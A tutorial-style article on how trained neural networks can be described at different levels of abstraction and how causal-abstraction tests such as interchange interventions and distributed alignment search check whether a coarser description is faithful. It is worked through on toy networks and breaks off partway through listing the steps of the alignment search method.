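# Levels of abstraction for explaining what a trained network computes

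## A network's computation and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs suit some task. No programmer writes the method the trained network uses, and in a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, that method is spread across billions of weights.

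Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on any input. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but they lack an account of those facts that people can follow. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a language model could be written out as a single giant mathematical function, but that function alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context. Researchers therefore describe networks more coarsely, with fewer variables, fewer steps, or only inputs and outputs. Each such description leaves something out, which raises the question of whether what remains is still true of the process inside the network.

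### A network for the larger of two numbers

A very small network makes the question easier to handle. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three units, and one output, z. The hidden units use a function with the name ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(n) = max(0, n). The rules are:

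- y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

With the inputs 3 and 5, the difference x₁ − x₂ is −2, so y₁ is 0. The difference x₂ − x₁ is 2, so y₂ is 2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 8, so y₃ is 8. Half of 0 + 2 + 8 is 5, the larger input.

This method works for any two positive numbers. At least one of y₁ and y₂ is always zero, and the other equals the distance between the inputs, so y₁ + y₂ = |x₁ − x₂|. Adding this distance to the sum of the inputs gives twice the larger input, which the output unit halves. The method fails for some negative inputs. On (−3, −5), the hidden units come to 2, 0 and 0 and the output is 1, although the larger input is −3. Because the weights were picked by hand rather than trained, the method is known from the start, and one can check any proposed description of the network against it.

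### States, traces and interventions

A state is the set of values that the network's variables have at one point in the computation. In a layered network the natural points are the layers, so the run on (3, 5) passes through the state (3, 5), then (0, 2, 8), then 5. The full sequence of states on one input is the trace:

(3, 5) → (0, 2, 8) → 5

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. Geiger and colleagues call this rule a "mechanism", and their version of the model also specifies each variable's possible values. The network above is a causal model with six variables. Four of the mechanisms are the formulas in the list. The mechanisms for the two inputs are constants, which we overwrite to give the network a new input. A variable is a parent of another if changing it can change the other while everything else is held fixed. So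 x₁ and x₂ are parents of each hidden unit, and the hidden units are parents of z. Because no chain of parents loops back on itself, exactly one assignment of values satisfies all the mechanisms. This assignment contains the same numbers as the trace, and we can recover their order by following the chain from parents to children.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Formally, it replaces the variable's rule with a constant. Suppose someone sets y₁ to 6 during the run on (3, 5). The other hidden units stay at 2 and 8, since neither depends on y₁, and the output becomes ½(6 + 2 + 8) = 8. No input produces this state, because y₁ and y₂ are never both positive in an ordinary run. A researcher who only observed ordinary runs would therefore never see how the output unit responds to it.

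Interventions also distinguish information that a network uses from information that it contains but does not use. Millière and Buckner illustrate unused information with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. A researcher can tell whether a network depends on a piece of information only by changing an activation and observing the effects downstream. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this method because researchers have such broad access to them. Neuroscientists can record and disturb only a little of a brain at a time, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that computing power is the only limit on what a researcher can observe or change in a network.

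### One network at four levels

The trace is the most detailed description and the narrowest. From (3, 5) → (0, 2, 8) → 5 one learns what happened on that occasion, including that y₁ contributed nothing. One can't learn whether y₁ ever contributes. (It does: on (5, 3) the hidden state is (2, 0, 8), and y₂ is the idle one.)

Anyone who has the rules can work out the trace for any input and the effect of any intervention. When there are only six variables, this amounts to understanding the network. The rules for a network with billions of weights are just as complete, but few people would say that someone who has them understands it.

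A shorter description gives the method as an algorithm over named variables. The algorithm adds the gap, which is the distance between the inputs, to their sum and halves the result. On (3, 5) the gap is 2, the sum is 8 and the answer is 5. This description holds for positive inputs. No single unit corresponds to the gap, which y₁ and y₂ represent together. Which of those two units is active also shows which input is larger, information that the gap alone doesn't contain.

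The input–output function is a still shorter description. For positive inputs, the output is the larger of the two. This description gives the output for each input but not how the network computes it. A programmer could get the same function by comparing the two numbers and returning the larger, without computing a gap or a sum. The two programs agree on every pair of positive inputs and differ only under intervention. If someone sets y₂ to 4 in the run on (3, 5), the gap becomes 4 and the network outputs 6, as the gap-and-sum algorithm predicts. A program that compares and returns can only output 3 or 5. Describing the network by the gap-and-sum algorithm is therefore a stronger claim than describing it by its function, and can be wrong in more ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a computational model must have causal structure on which one can intervene, so they count a pure specification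 of inputs and outputs as mathematics, not as a model of a computation. Whether such a specification can explain anything about the process is disputed.

### Marr, Creel and Cousot on the levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that every information-processing machine needs explanation at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr observed that these conditions uniquely define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented, such as in decimal digits, and the procedure for adding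 them, such as starting with the last digits and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical device, which may be a child with a pencil or a register full of transistors even when the algorithm is the same.

Marr called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely", and thought that some phenomena could be explained using only one or two of them. The eye's hardware mostly explains an afterimage. An explanation of the Necker cube, the line drawing that flips between two depths, has to mention the two possible interpretations. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper, listed four levels, with a separate one for the point at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms".

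The philosopher Kathleen Creel started from a different worry, that scientists now rely on programs that are opaque to them. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about such a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one actual run, including its hardware and data. Her example of the last is a balloon-borne telescope where cosmic rays flip bits in memory, an error nobody would find by studying the algorithm or the code. She argues that any of the three can be present without the others, as in neural networks. Someone with the weights of a small enough network can trace each unit's response to a new image and predict the classification, but still not know how the learned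 algorithm arrives at it. Understanding one path from input to output also doesn't make the whole program transparent, since that path might lead only to an error message.

In computer science the levels have a mathematical form. To give a program a semantics is to say precisely what its behaviour is, and Cousot (1997), in *Constructive Design of a Hierarchy of Semantics of a Transition System*, derived the main kinds of semantics from one another. He began with a set of states and a relation that pairs each state with its possible successors. The finest semantics in the derivation is the set of all maximal traces: sequences in which each state follows from the one before, and which either end in a state without successors or go on for ever. Next comes a map that keeps the first and last state of each finite trace and discards everything between. Applied to the small network, it turns (3,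 5) → (0, 2, 8) → 5 into the pair of (3, 5) and 5. Collecting these pairs gives an input–output relation, and a rearrangement of the relation gives a function from each starting state to its possible results. Further up stand semantics that deal only in properties, for example the set of starting states that guarantee some property of the result. (For the output to exceed 4 on positive inputs, at least one input must exceed 4.)

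Cousot calls an abstraction exact when applying the map to the finer semantics gives precisely the coarser one, and approximate when the coarser one may include more. In *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot build a second hierarchy that ends in an approximate abstraction, which keeps only an interval for each variable. If both inputs of the small network lie between 1 and 5, interval arithmetic puts y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 4, y₃ between 2 and 10, and the output between 1 and 9, while the output's true range is 1 to 5. The computed range is safe, but it is loose because separate intervals don't record that y₁ and y₂ are never both positive.

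Laid against the four descriptions of the network, the schemes match in part:

| Description | Marr | Creel | Cousot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of one run | No level of its own | Run transparency | One member of the trace semantics |
| Rules for every trace | Implementation, if the units count as the machine | Structural transparency, for someone who sees how the rules produce the result | Transition relation |
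| Algorithm over named variables | Algorithmic | Functional transparency | No fixed place |
| Input–output function | Computational, but only the "what" | None | Relational and denotational semantics |

The terms for these levels are easy to confuse. Creel's "functional" transparency concerns the algorithm, and Creel likens it to Marr's algorithmic level, whereas a functional description in the sense of the table's last row contains no algorithm. Marr's computational level is richer than an input–output function because it also includes why this function is the right one. For example, we can define the larger of two numbers as the one that neither number exceeds, but a network's weights don't contain the reason someone would want it, such as to settle an auction.

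Hardware causes a second mismatch. Marr used "implementation" to mean physical parts such as wires and transistors, and he mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine made of wooden Tinkertoys. Weights are not physical in that way, since the same weights can run on different chips and a person could work through the small network on paper. If the chip is the machine, the four formulas are an algorithm that it runs. So the level of a description depends on what counts as the machine. People who apply Marr's scheme to networks mostly treat the units as the machine and leave out the chip.

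The accounts differ most in how their levels are related. Cousot's coarser semantics can be calculated from the finer ones, provided that taking a step and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening and then taking the step. Marr's levels constrain each other only weakly, and Creel's are independent. Creel's claim is compatible with Cousot's because Creel is talking about what people know and Cousot about what a finer description determines. The rules of a large network determine its input–output function exactly, but a person can have all those rules without knowing what the function is. Cousot's hierarchy has no ready-made level for the algorithm. It goes directly from full traces to end points, while most useful descriptions of a trained network lie between the two, where somebody has to propose the variables.

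### Marr's levels in work on language models

Several recent papers sort research on language models by Marr's levels. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with claims about one ability. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then the subject's number, then the matching form of the verb is algorithmic. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about implementation. They judged that much of the research up to 2024 had focused on implementation and that the computational level remained relatively unexplored.

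*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts at the computational level because that level includes the training objective, the one thing people know for certain about a language model. The objective is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This alone suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found this effect in experiments on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. When asked how many letters a list contained, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The result is good evidence that the objective affects behaviour. It also shows that "what the network computes" can mean three different things: the task of counting, the objective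 of predicting text, or the network's actual mapping, which is mostly right for 30 and mostly wrong for 29. Only the mapping is an input–output function in the sense used for the small network.

Some papers draw the boundaries between levels differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, equates Marr's computational level with the input–output mapping and splits his implementation level into three: intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, because the levels are only loosely connected, a symbolic account may still be right about the problem a network solves even if the network's algorithm involves no symbols. This is especially so because networks learn from symbolic systems such as language,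 computer code and mathematics.

### Five ways to a coarser description

Marr's scheme names the levels but gives no procedure for getting from one to the next, which requires operations on the variables themselves. Geiger and colleagues list a reversible translation of the variables, which loses no information, and three operations that lose some: merging variables, merging values, and "marginalization", which removes variables from the model. If we count the two kinds of merging as one operation, grouping, and add rounding and selecting, there are five operations: translation, grouping, marginalization, rounding, and selecting.

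Relabelling replaces the variables with others from which the originals can be recovered, such as the sum and signed difference of x₁ and x₂. Grouping treats several values as one value, or several variables as one variable, as when y₁ and y₂ are combined into the gap. Rounding groups numbers that are close together, which introduces a small error, so that a weight of 0.499 counts as ½. Selecting keeps only the variables that matter for the behaviour in question. For example, if the first input is always the larger, y₂ is always zero and can be left out. Dropping a step removes a variable and includes its effect in the rules for the remaining variables. Dropping all three hidden units in this way leaves a single rule that gives z directly from x₁ and x₂.

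## How to test whether a coarser description is faithful

A coarser description of a network is faithful if its predictions hold for the network's internal process, including after interventions, as well as for its outputs. Testing this requires an abstraction map, which is a rule that translates each state of the network into a state of the coarser description. We can then compute the coarser state after one step either by running the network for a step and translating the result, or by translating first and then running the coarser step. The commuting condition is that both methods always give the same answer.

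A counter that adds 7 at every step can be faithfully described by its last digit alone. From 48 the counter goes to 55, whose last digit is 5. Starting from just the last digit of 48, which is 8, adding 7 and dropping the ten also gives 5. The two results match for every starting number. A description that records only whether the number is above 50 is not faithful. The counter goes from 40 to 47 and from 48 to 55. Both starting numbers are described as "not above 50", but 55 is above 50 and 47 is not, so no rule that uses only this description can give the right result for both. A coarser description fails this test whenever it treats two states as the same but treats their successors as different.

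In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, a suitable map adds y₁ and y₂ to get the gap and takes y₃ as the sum. For the input (3, 5), the map translates the hidden state (0, 2, 8) to a gap of 2 and a sum of 8. These match the gap and sum computed directly from 3 and 5.

### Jenner's version and its two useless solutions

Erik Jenner's *Research agenda*, an early plan for a theory of how to simplify computations, states the commuting condition for computations in general. A computation here consists of a set of memory states, a function that carries out a single step, a test for whether it has finished, and functions that turn inputs into memory states and memory states into outputs. An abstraction is a map from memory states to a set of abstract states, together with an abstract step that satisfies the commuting condition. If at least one memory state maps to each abstract state,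 the map and the original step determine the abstract step, so the map is the only free choice.

Two maps always satisfy the condition but are useless. One maps every state to itself, so the abstraction is just the full computation. The other maps all states to a single abstract state, which always follows itself. Jenner proposed two further requirements to exclude them. The abstraction should be as small or simple as possible, which excludes the full copy, and it should help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about, which excludes the single state. Jenner conceded that much of the difficulty lies in how vague these requirements are. They don't specify how to measure simplicity or how to weigh it against predictive value.

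The framework also pairs each step of the computation with exactly one abstract step, although one step of an algorithm often corresponds to several steps in a network. Jenner expected most abstractions to be "leaky" in practice, meaning they satisfy the condition only approximately.

### Adding interventions

Jenner's condition treats a state as one undivided thing, while an algorithm over named variables makes claims about the parts. The gap-and-sum algorithm implies that someone could change the gap, leave the sum alone, and get a particular output. To test such a claim one has to intervene on the network and on the algorithm and compare the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as an equation:

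τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

- L is the low-level causal model, here the network, and H is the high-level one, here the algorithm.
- i is an intervention on L, and "L under i" is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) is the abstraction map, which translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables.
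- ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

Suppose the intervention i sets y₁ to 4 and y₂ to 0 during the run on (3, 5). On the left side of the equation, the hidden state becomes (4, 0, 8) and the output is ½(4 + 0 + 8) = 6. τ translates these to a gap of 4, a sum of 8 and an answer of 6. On the right side, ω turns the intervention into "set the gap to 4". The algorithm still computes a sum of 8 from 3 and 5, and its answer is also 6.

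H is an exact transformation of L if the equation holds for every intervention that ω translates and two other conditions are met. First, each intervention that H allows must be the translation of at least one intervention on L. Second, if one intervention on L extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced exact transformations for models that involve chance, and used cholesterol to show what goes wrong without one. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it made the disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises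 HDL by the same amount, the total rises equally but the effects on the heart are opposite. Both diets translate to "raise total cholesterol", so no single rule for the effect of total cholesterol can be correct for both.

Rubenstein and colleagues also proved that if a second model is an exact transformation of a first, and a third is an exact transformation of the second, then the third is an exact transformation of the first. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in stages and check each stage separately.

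### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities can make two quite different probabilistic models look alike, and so can a convenient choice of ω, because the definition doesn't tie ω to τ. They therefore removed the probabilities and let τ determine ω. For what they call strong abstraction, they also required the correspondence to hold for every intervention on the high-level model's variables, not just a selected few.

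Their example of an election shows how much depends on which interventions are allowed. In the detailed model, 99 people vote for or against a proposition after a campaign that may run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarser model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and the winner. If the advertisements are the only thing anyone can change, the coarser model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. But if someone could also fix voter 3's vote, it isn't clear what that intervention should correspond to in the coarser model, because it doesn't fix the total of voter 3's group. In a neural network, a researcher can set any unit to any value. Computing power limits how many interventions a test can include, but the researcher decides which kinds to allow.

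Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in Beckers and Halpern's sequence, and the one they expected to be most useful. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues also allow a group of leftover variables, which the description ignores. Each of the other groups has a map from the values of its members to a value of its high-level variable. Together these maps make up τ. They also define ω, which treats setting all the members of a group as setting the corresponding high-level variable. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation holds for all interventions of this kind.

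For the small network, y₁ and y₂ form the group for the gap, and each remaining variable has its own group. Setting y₁ alone has no translation, just as with the single voter. The output unit computes ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), which equals half the total of the gap and the sum, whatever values the hidden units take. On positive inputs, y₁ + y₂ is always |x₁ − x₂| and y₃ is always x₁ + x₂. These facts prove, without any experiment, that the gap-and-sum algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

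Beckers and Halpern suspected that requiring separate groups was not really an extra condition. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) summarises their conjecture as the claim that any abstraction that allows all high-level interventions is already basically constructive. Geiger and colleagues also connect the idea to computer science by treating Cousot and Cousot's abstract interpretation as the special case in which each high-level variable corresponds to one low-level variable.

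A description can satisfy the definition of constructive abstraction while covering very little of the network's computation. The plain input–output function passes, for example, because the definition allows all the hidden units to be left unmapped. The definition also doesn't limit how complicated the maps between levels can be, which becomes a serious problem when people can freely relabel the variables.

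### Two algorithms for the larger number

Few trained networks allow a proof like the one above, so researchers have to experiment. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. During a run on one input, the base, they set part of the network to the values it takes on another input, the source. They make the matching change to the algorithm's variable and compare the outputs. The method is practical because researchers don't need to know beforehand which activations stand for which value of the variable. They get both by running the network and the algorithm on the source input.

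*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their sum at some location. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's sum, 1 + 2, with the source's, 4 + 5, makes the algorithm output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location holds the sum, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too.

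The same method distinguishes the two programs that find the larger of two positive numbers, even though their ordinary outputs always agree. Algorithm A determines which number is larger and returns it. Algorithm B is the gap-and-sum algorithm.

Suppose the base input is (3, 5) and the source input is (9, 5). On the source, unit y₁ is 4 and y₂ is 0. When these values are copied into the run on the base, where y₃ is 8, the network outputs 6. The matching variable in A is the result of the comparison. On the source, the first number is larger, so copying that result into the run on the base makes A return 3. The matching variable in B is the gap, which is 4 on the source. Combining this gap with the base's sum of 8 makes B return 6 also.

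| | Run on (3, 5) | Run on (9, 5) | Run on (3, 5), middle value from (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Algorithm A | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Algorithm B | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The intervention tests what y₁ and y₂ contribute, so it doesn't matter that 6 is the wrong answer to "which is larger, 3 or 5?" The two variables contribute a distance.

It is easy to prefer A by mistake. Geiger and colleagues use this network as an example and simplify it in three stages, presenting each model as a constructive abstraction of the one before. They remove y₃ and let the output depend directly on the inputs, combine y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and reduce that variable's values to 1 and 0. The final model returns x₁ if the variable is 1 and x₂ if it is 0, which is algorithm A. The journal article gives the condition for a 1 as y₁ ≥ 0. They must have meant y₁ > 0, because ReLU never produces a negative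 number, so under the printed condition the variable would always be 1 and the model would always return x₁.

With this correction the final model gives the right output on every pair, but it is still not a constructive abstraction of the network, because on the swap in the table the network gives 6 and the model gives 3. The first two stages are sound, but the third is not, because it assigns the same value, 1, to (4, 0) and (1, 0), which lead to different outputs when the rest of the run stays the same. Total cholesterol failed for the same reason. The swap can't be excluded from the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the maps of a constructive abstraction must cover every value that some input produces, so every interchange intervention on its groups belongs to the test.

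### Degrees of faithfulness

The equation either holds or fails, and for trained networks it will usually fail somewhere. Researchers therefore need a way to say how nearly a description is right. Geiger and colleagues build a score out of three choices:

- a measure of similarity, which compares the translated state of the network with the state of the high-level model after the corresponding intervention
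- a probability distribution over interventions, which fixes how often each one occurs in the test
- a statistic, such as the mean, which turns all the comparisons into one number

If the score passes some threshold, the description counts as an approximate abstraction.

The most common score of this kind is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the description give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the description's ordinary accuracy at predicting the network's output.

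For the small network we can calculate the score exactly. If each input is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 100 input pairs, and so 10,000 combinations of a base and a source. Algorithm B scores 100%. Algorithm A matches the network only if x₁ − x₂ is the same, sign included, in the base and the source. This is true of 670 combinations, so A scores 6.7%, although its accuracy on ordinary outputs is 100%.

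The gap is this wide partly because the output can be any of many numbers. If a network has only two possible answers, a wrong description will often match it by luck. A description can also score well if most swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and they do. In their experiments on language models, Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore looked for "impactful" swaps, which should change the algorithm's answer.

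These experiments used sentence pairs with words such as "every", "some" and "no", where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After training on the task, BERT, an early language model, got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The hypothesis was that a successful network compares matching phrases in the two sentences, such as their objects, and builds the answer from those comparisons. For each kind of phrase, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried swaps between all million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between any two members worked in both directions. For almost every kind of phrase, this set contained a substantial share of the examples for BERT and a much smaller share for the LSTM.

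They also trained probes, small models that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes could predict the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location in BERT, but the swaps identified only a few locations where that information affected the answer.

An average of 90% means that one swap in ten fails, and the failures could be anywhere. The largest consistent set instead identifies particular examples on which the hypothesis holds without exception. But the experimenters select the set because its swaps succeed, so we can't infer from its size how well the hypothesis would do on new examples of the same kind.

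A small change to the network for the larger number shows what an average can hide. Add a fourth hidden unit, y₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 19), and add 100 times its value to the output. With whole numbers from 1 to 10, this unit is zero on every input except (10, 10), where it equals 1 and the output becomes 110. Algorithm B now fails on every swap whose base is (10, 10) and on no others. The three summaries look very different:

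- Its interchange-intervention accuracy is 99%.
- Its average error is 1.
- Its largest error is 100.

The largest consistent set contains 99 of the 100 inputs, leaving out only the one on which the network does something else.

If the inputs ran from 1 to 1,000 and a similar unit responded only to (1000, 1000), one swap in a million would fail, and a test of 1,000 random swaps would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure. The average is the right summary when a rare failure is harmless, but someone who wants to know whether a network ever behaves in a certain way needs the worst case. Geiger and colleagues mention a version of approximate abstraction, by Sander Beckers and colleagues, that takes the largest distance over all interventions instead of the average. However, nobody can try all interventions on a large network, and the largest error in a sample may be far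 below the true maximum. It is often better to choose the interventions deliberately, with more weight on unusual inputs, and to report the scores for different kinds of input separately.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

All these tests assume that a network's response to an intervention shows something about how it works without one. Critics object that an intervention can put the network into a state that no input produces, where its behavior may be unrelated to how it normally works.

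*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes the objection precise. When an intervention is meant to make a network treat its input as a member of some class, the resulting state is divergent if it lies outside the set of states that real members of the class produce. Some divergence is harmless, for instance if it affects only activations that later layers don't use. Harmful divergence involves what the paper calls hidden pathways, which are units, directions or larger parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary runs of a given kind but become active under the intervention and influence the result.

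The swap that separated algorithms A and B does not have this problem. It produced the hidden state (4, 0, 8), which the network also produces when it runs normally on the input (6, 2). The output unit depends only on the hidden units, so it outputs 6 in both cases.

Other swaps do produce hidden states outside the ordinary range. With (1, 2) as the base and (9, 1) as the source, the hidden state becomes (8, 0, 3), which is impossible for positive inputs because no two positive numbers have a difference of 8 and a sum of 3. Of the 10,000 combinations of whole numbers from 1 to 10, 660 lead to such a state. Leaving out those 660 raises A's score from 6.7% to only about 7.2%, so the case against A doesn't depend on them.

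A pathway that ordinary inputs never activate can make a good description look worse than it is. Suppose the original network had an extra unit, w = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − y₃), between the hidden layer and the output, with its value added to the output. On positive inputs the difference is always smaller than the sum, so w is always zero and ordinary runs don't change. But in the state (8, 0, 3), w is 5, and the network outputs 10.5 where algorithm B gives 5.5. B's score drops to 95.8%, even though it is still right about every step of every ordinary run. These failures matter if the description will be used to edit the network's activations, but not if it only needs to explain how the network handles positive numbers.

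The opposite error is more troubling because it makes a bad description look perfect. Suppose a network's task is to output 1 if some feature is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. The network has three internal numbers, a, b and c. Both a and c are 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, b is always 0, and the output is c + 2b. In ordinary runs, the output therefore comes from c alone, and a has no effect on anything.

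Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum a + b carries the feature, and replaces the base run's sum with the source run's while keeping the difference a − b fixed. If the feature is absent in the base and present in the source, the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays 0, so a and b both become ½. The output changes from 0 to 0 + 2 × ½ = 1, as the hypothesis predicts. In the reverse case, a becomes ½ and b becomes −½, and the output changes from 1 to 0. If the feature is the same in both runs, nothing changes. The hypothesis scores 100%, but the swap works only because it activates b, which does nothing in ordinary runs.

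Interchange interventions are much more restricted than arbitrary ones because they use only values that real inputs produce. Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish the two definitions in the same way, since an exact transformation may involve interventions far from anything the network normally does, whereas constructive abstraction stays with what happens on actual inputs. This restriction only partly answers the objection, because ordinary values can still be combined in new ways. In the example with a, b and c, both values of the sum are ordinary, but their combination with an old difference is new. The state (8, 0, 3) likewise combines ordinary parts into something that never occurs.

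A second reply is that experiments are supposed to create unusual situations. If y₁ and y₂ could take only the values that the current input produces, nobody could find out what they contribute. This is true, so novelty alone is no reason to discard a result. That decision should depend on whether the part of the network after the intervention receives a familiar kind of state, as the output unit does with (4, 0, 8).

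One could also defend the hypothesis about a + b. Setting that sum does control the output, and if we treat the sum and the difference as the network's variables, the equation with τ and ω holds without exception. On this view, the experiment did reveal a fact about the network, and the only mistake would be to conclude that the network uses the same route in ordinary runs. But people who ask how a network computes something usually want to know the route, and a description that gets it wrong can fail as soon as someone removes or changes c.

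In a small network, a researcher can list every ordinary state and check each swap against the list. In a large one, the researcher can record the range of each activation, and of the combinations under study, over many ordinary inputs, then check whether a swap produces values outside those ranges. Here this check would catch the error, since b is 0 in every ordinary run and ½ or −½ in every swap that changes the output. But it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the state (8, 0, 3), where each number is within its normal range.

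## Relabelling variables

A relabelling replaces one set of variables with another so that each combination of old values matches exactly one combination of new values, and vice versa. Such a map is called a bijection. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, for example, we can replace the inputs x₁ and x₂ with their sum s = x₁ + x₂ and their signed difference d = x₁ − x₂. The inputs (3, 5) become s = 8 and d = −2, and we can recover the originals as x₁ = ½(s + d) = 3 and x₂ = ½(s − d) = 5.

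To get the rules for the new variables, we translate their values back into the old variables, apply the old rules, and translate the results forward where necessary. Here we get y₁ = ReLU(d), y₂ = ReLU(−d) and y₃ = ReLU(s), so each hidden unit now has one parent instead of two. Geiger and colleagues prove that, for any network and any bijection, a model relabelled in this way is an exact transformation of the original, so the equation with τ and ω holds for every intervention on the new variables.

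Relabelling changes which interventions are simple. If s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, setting s to 10 while d stays at −2 changes x₁ to 4 and x₂ to 6. If d had been 4, the same intervention would have changed them to 7 and 3. So intervening on one new variable requires changing several old ones together, and the right change depends on the values they already have.

Relabelling can give a separate variable to something that several units represent jointly. This doesn't make the description coarser, but it is useful preparation for grouping. Geiger, Harding and Icard call relabelling followed by grouping "abstraction-under-translation", and propose it as the definition of a system implementing an algorithm. Their definition doesn't specify which relabellings are allowed, and most of the disagreement is about that.

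### A network turned by 20 degrees

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why relabelling is necessary. The network computes "and": its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only if both inputs are true. Its rules, with rounded weights, are:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
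- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If we plot the two inputs as a point, the hidden units give the coordinates of that point after a rotation of 20 degrees around the origin.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
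| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The obvious algorithm keeps each input in its own variable and then combines them. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second, and tests this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm takes "true" from the source and already has "true" for the second input, so it answers "true". The network takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94, which gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". The guess is wrong. (It still scores 94%, because this is the only one of the 16 combinations of base and source on which the swap of h₁ fails.)

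Turning the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two new variables, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals x₁, and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁, which equals x₂. To make the same swap, the researcher turns both hidden states back, replaces the base's first number with the source's to get (1, 1), and turns the result forward again. The hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true". With these variables, the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 combinations, whichever input is swapped. The algorithm was right, and the first test failed only because the researcher had assumed that each variable is stored in its own unit.

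### Learning the rotation

There is little reason to expect a trained network to keep one variable in each unit. Training rewards correct outputs, and rotating a hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate. In the 1980s, researchers such as Paul Smolensky argued that networks spread each concept over many units and that each unit helps represent many concepts. Earlier tests of causal abstraction still assigned each variable its own set of units, and researchers had to search through possible assignments by brute force.

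Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation instead. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the layer's rotated coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. The search begins with an arbitrary rotation.
3. The researcher picks a base input and one or more source inputs, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and records its answer as the target.
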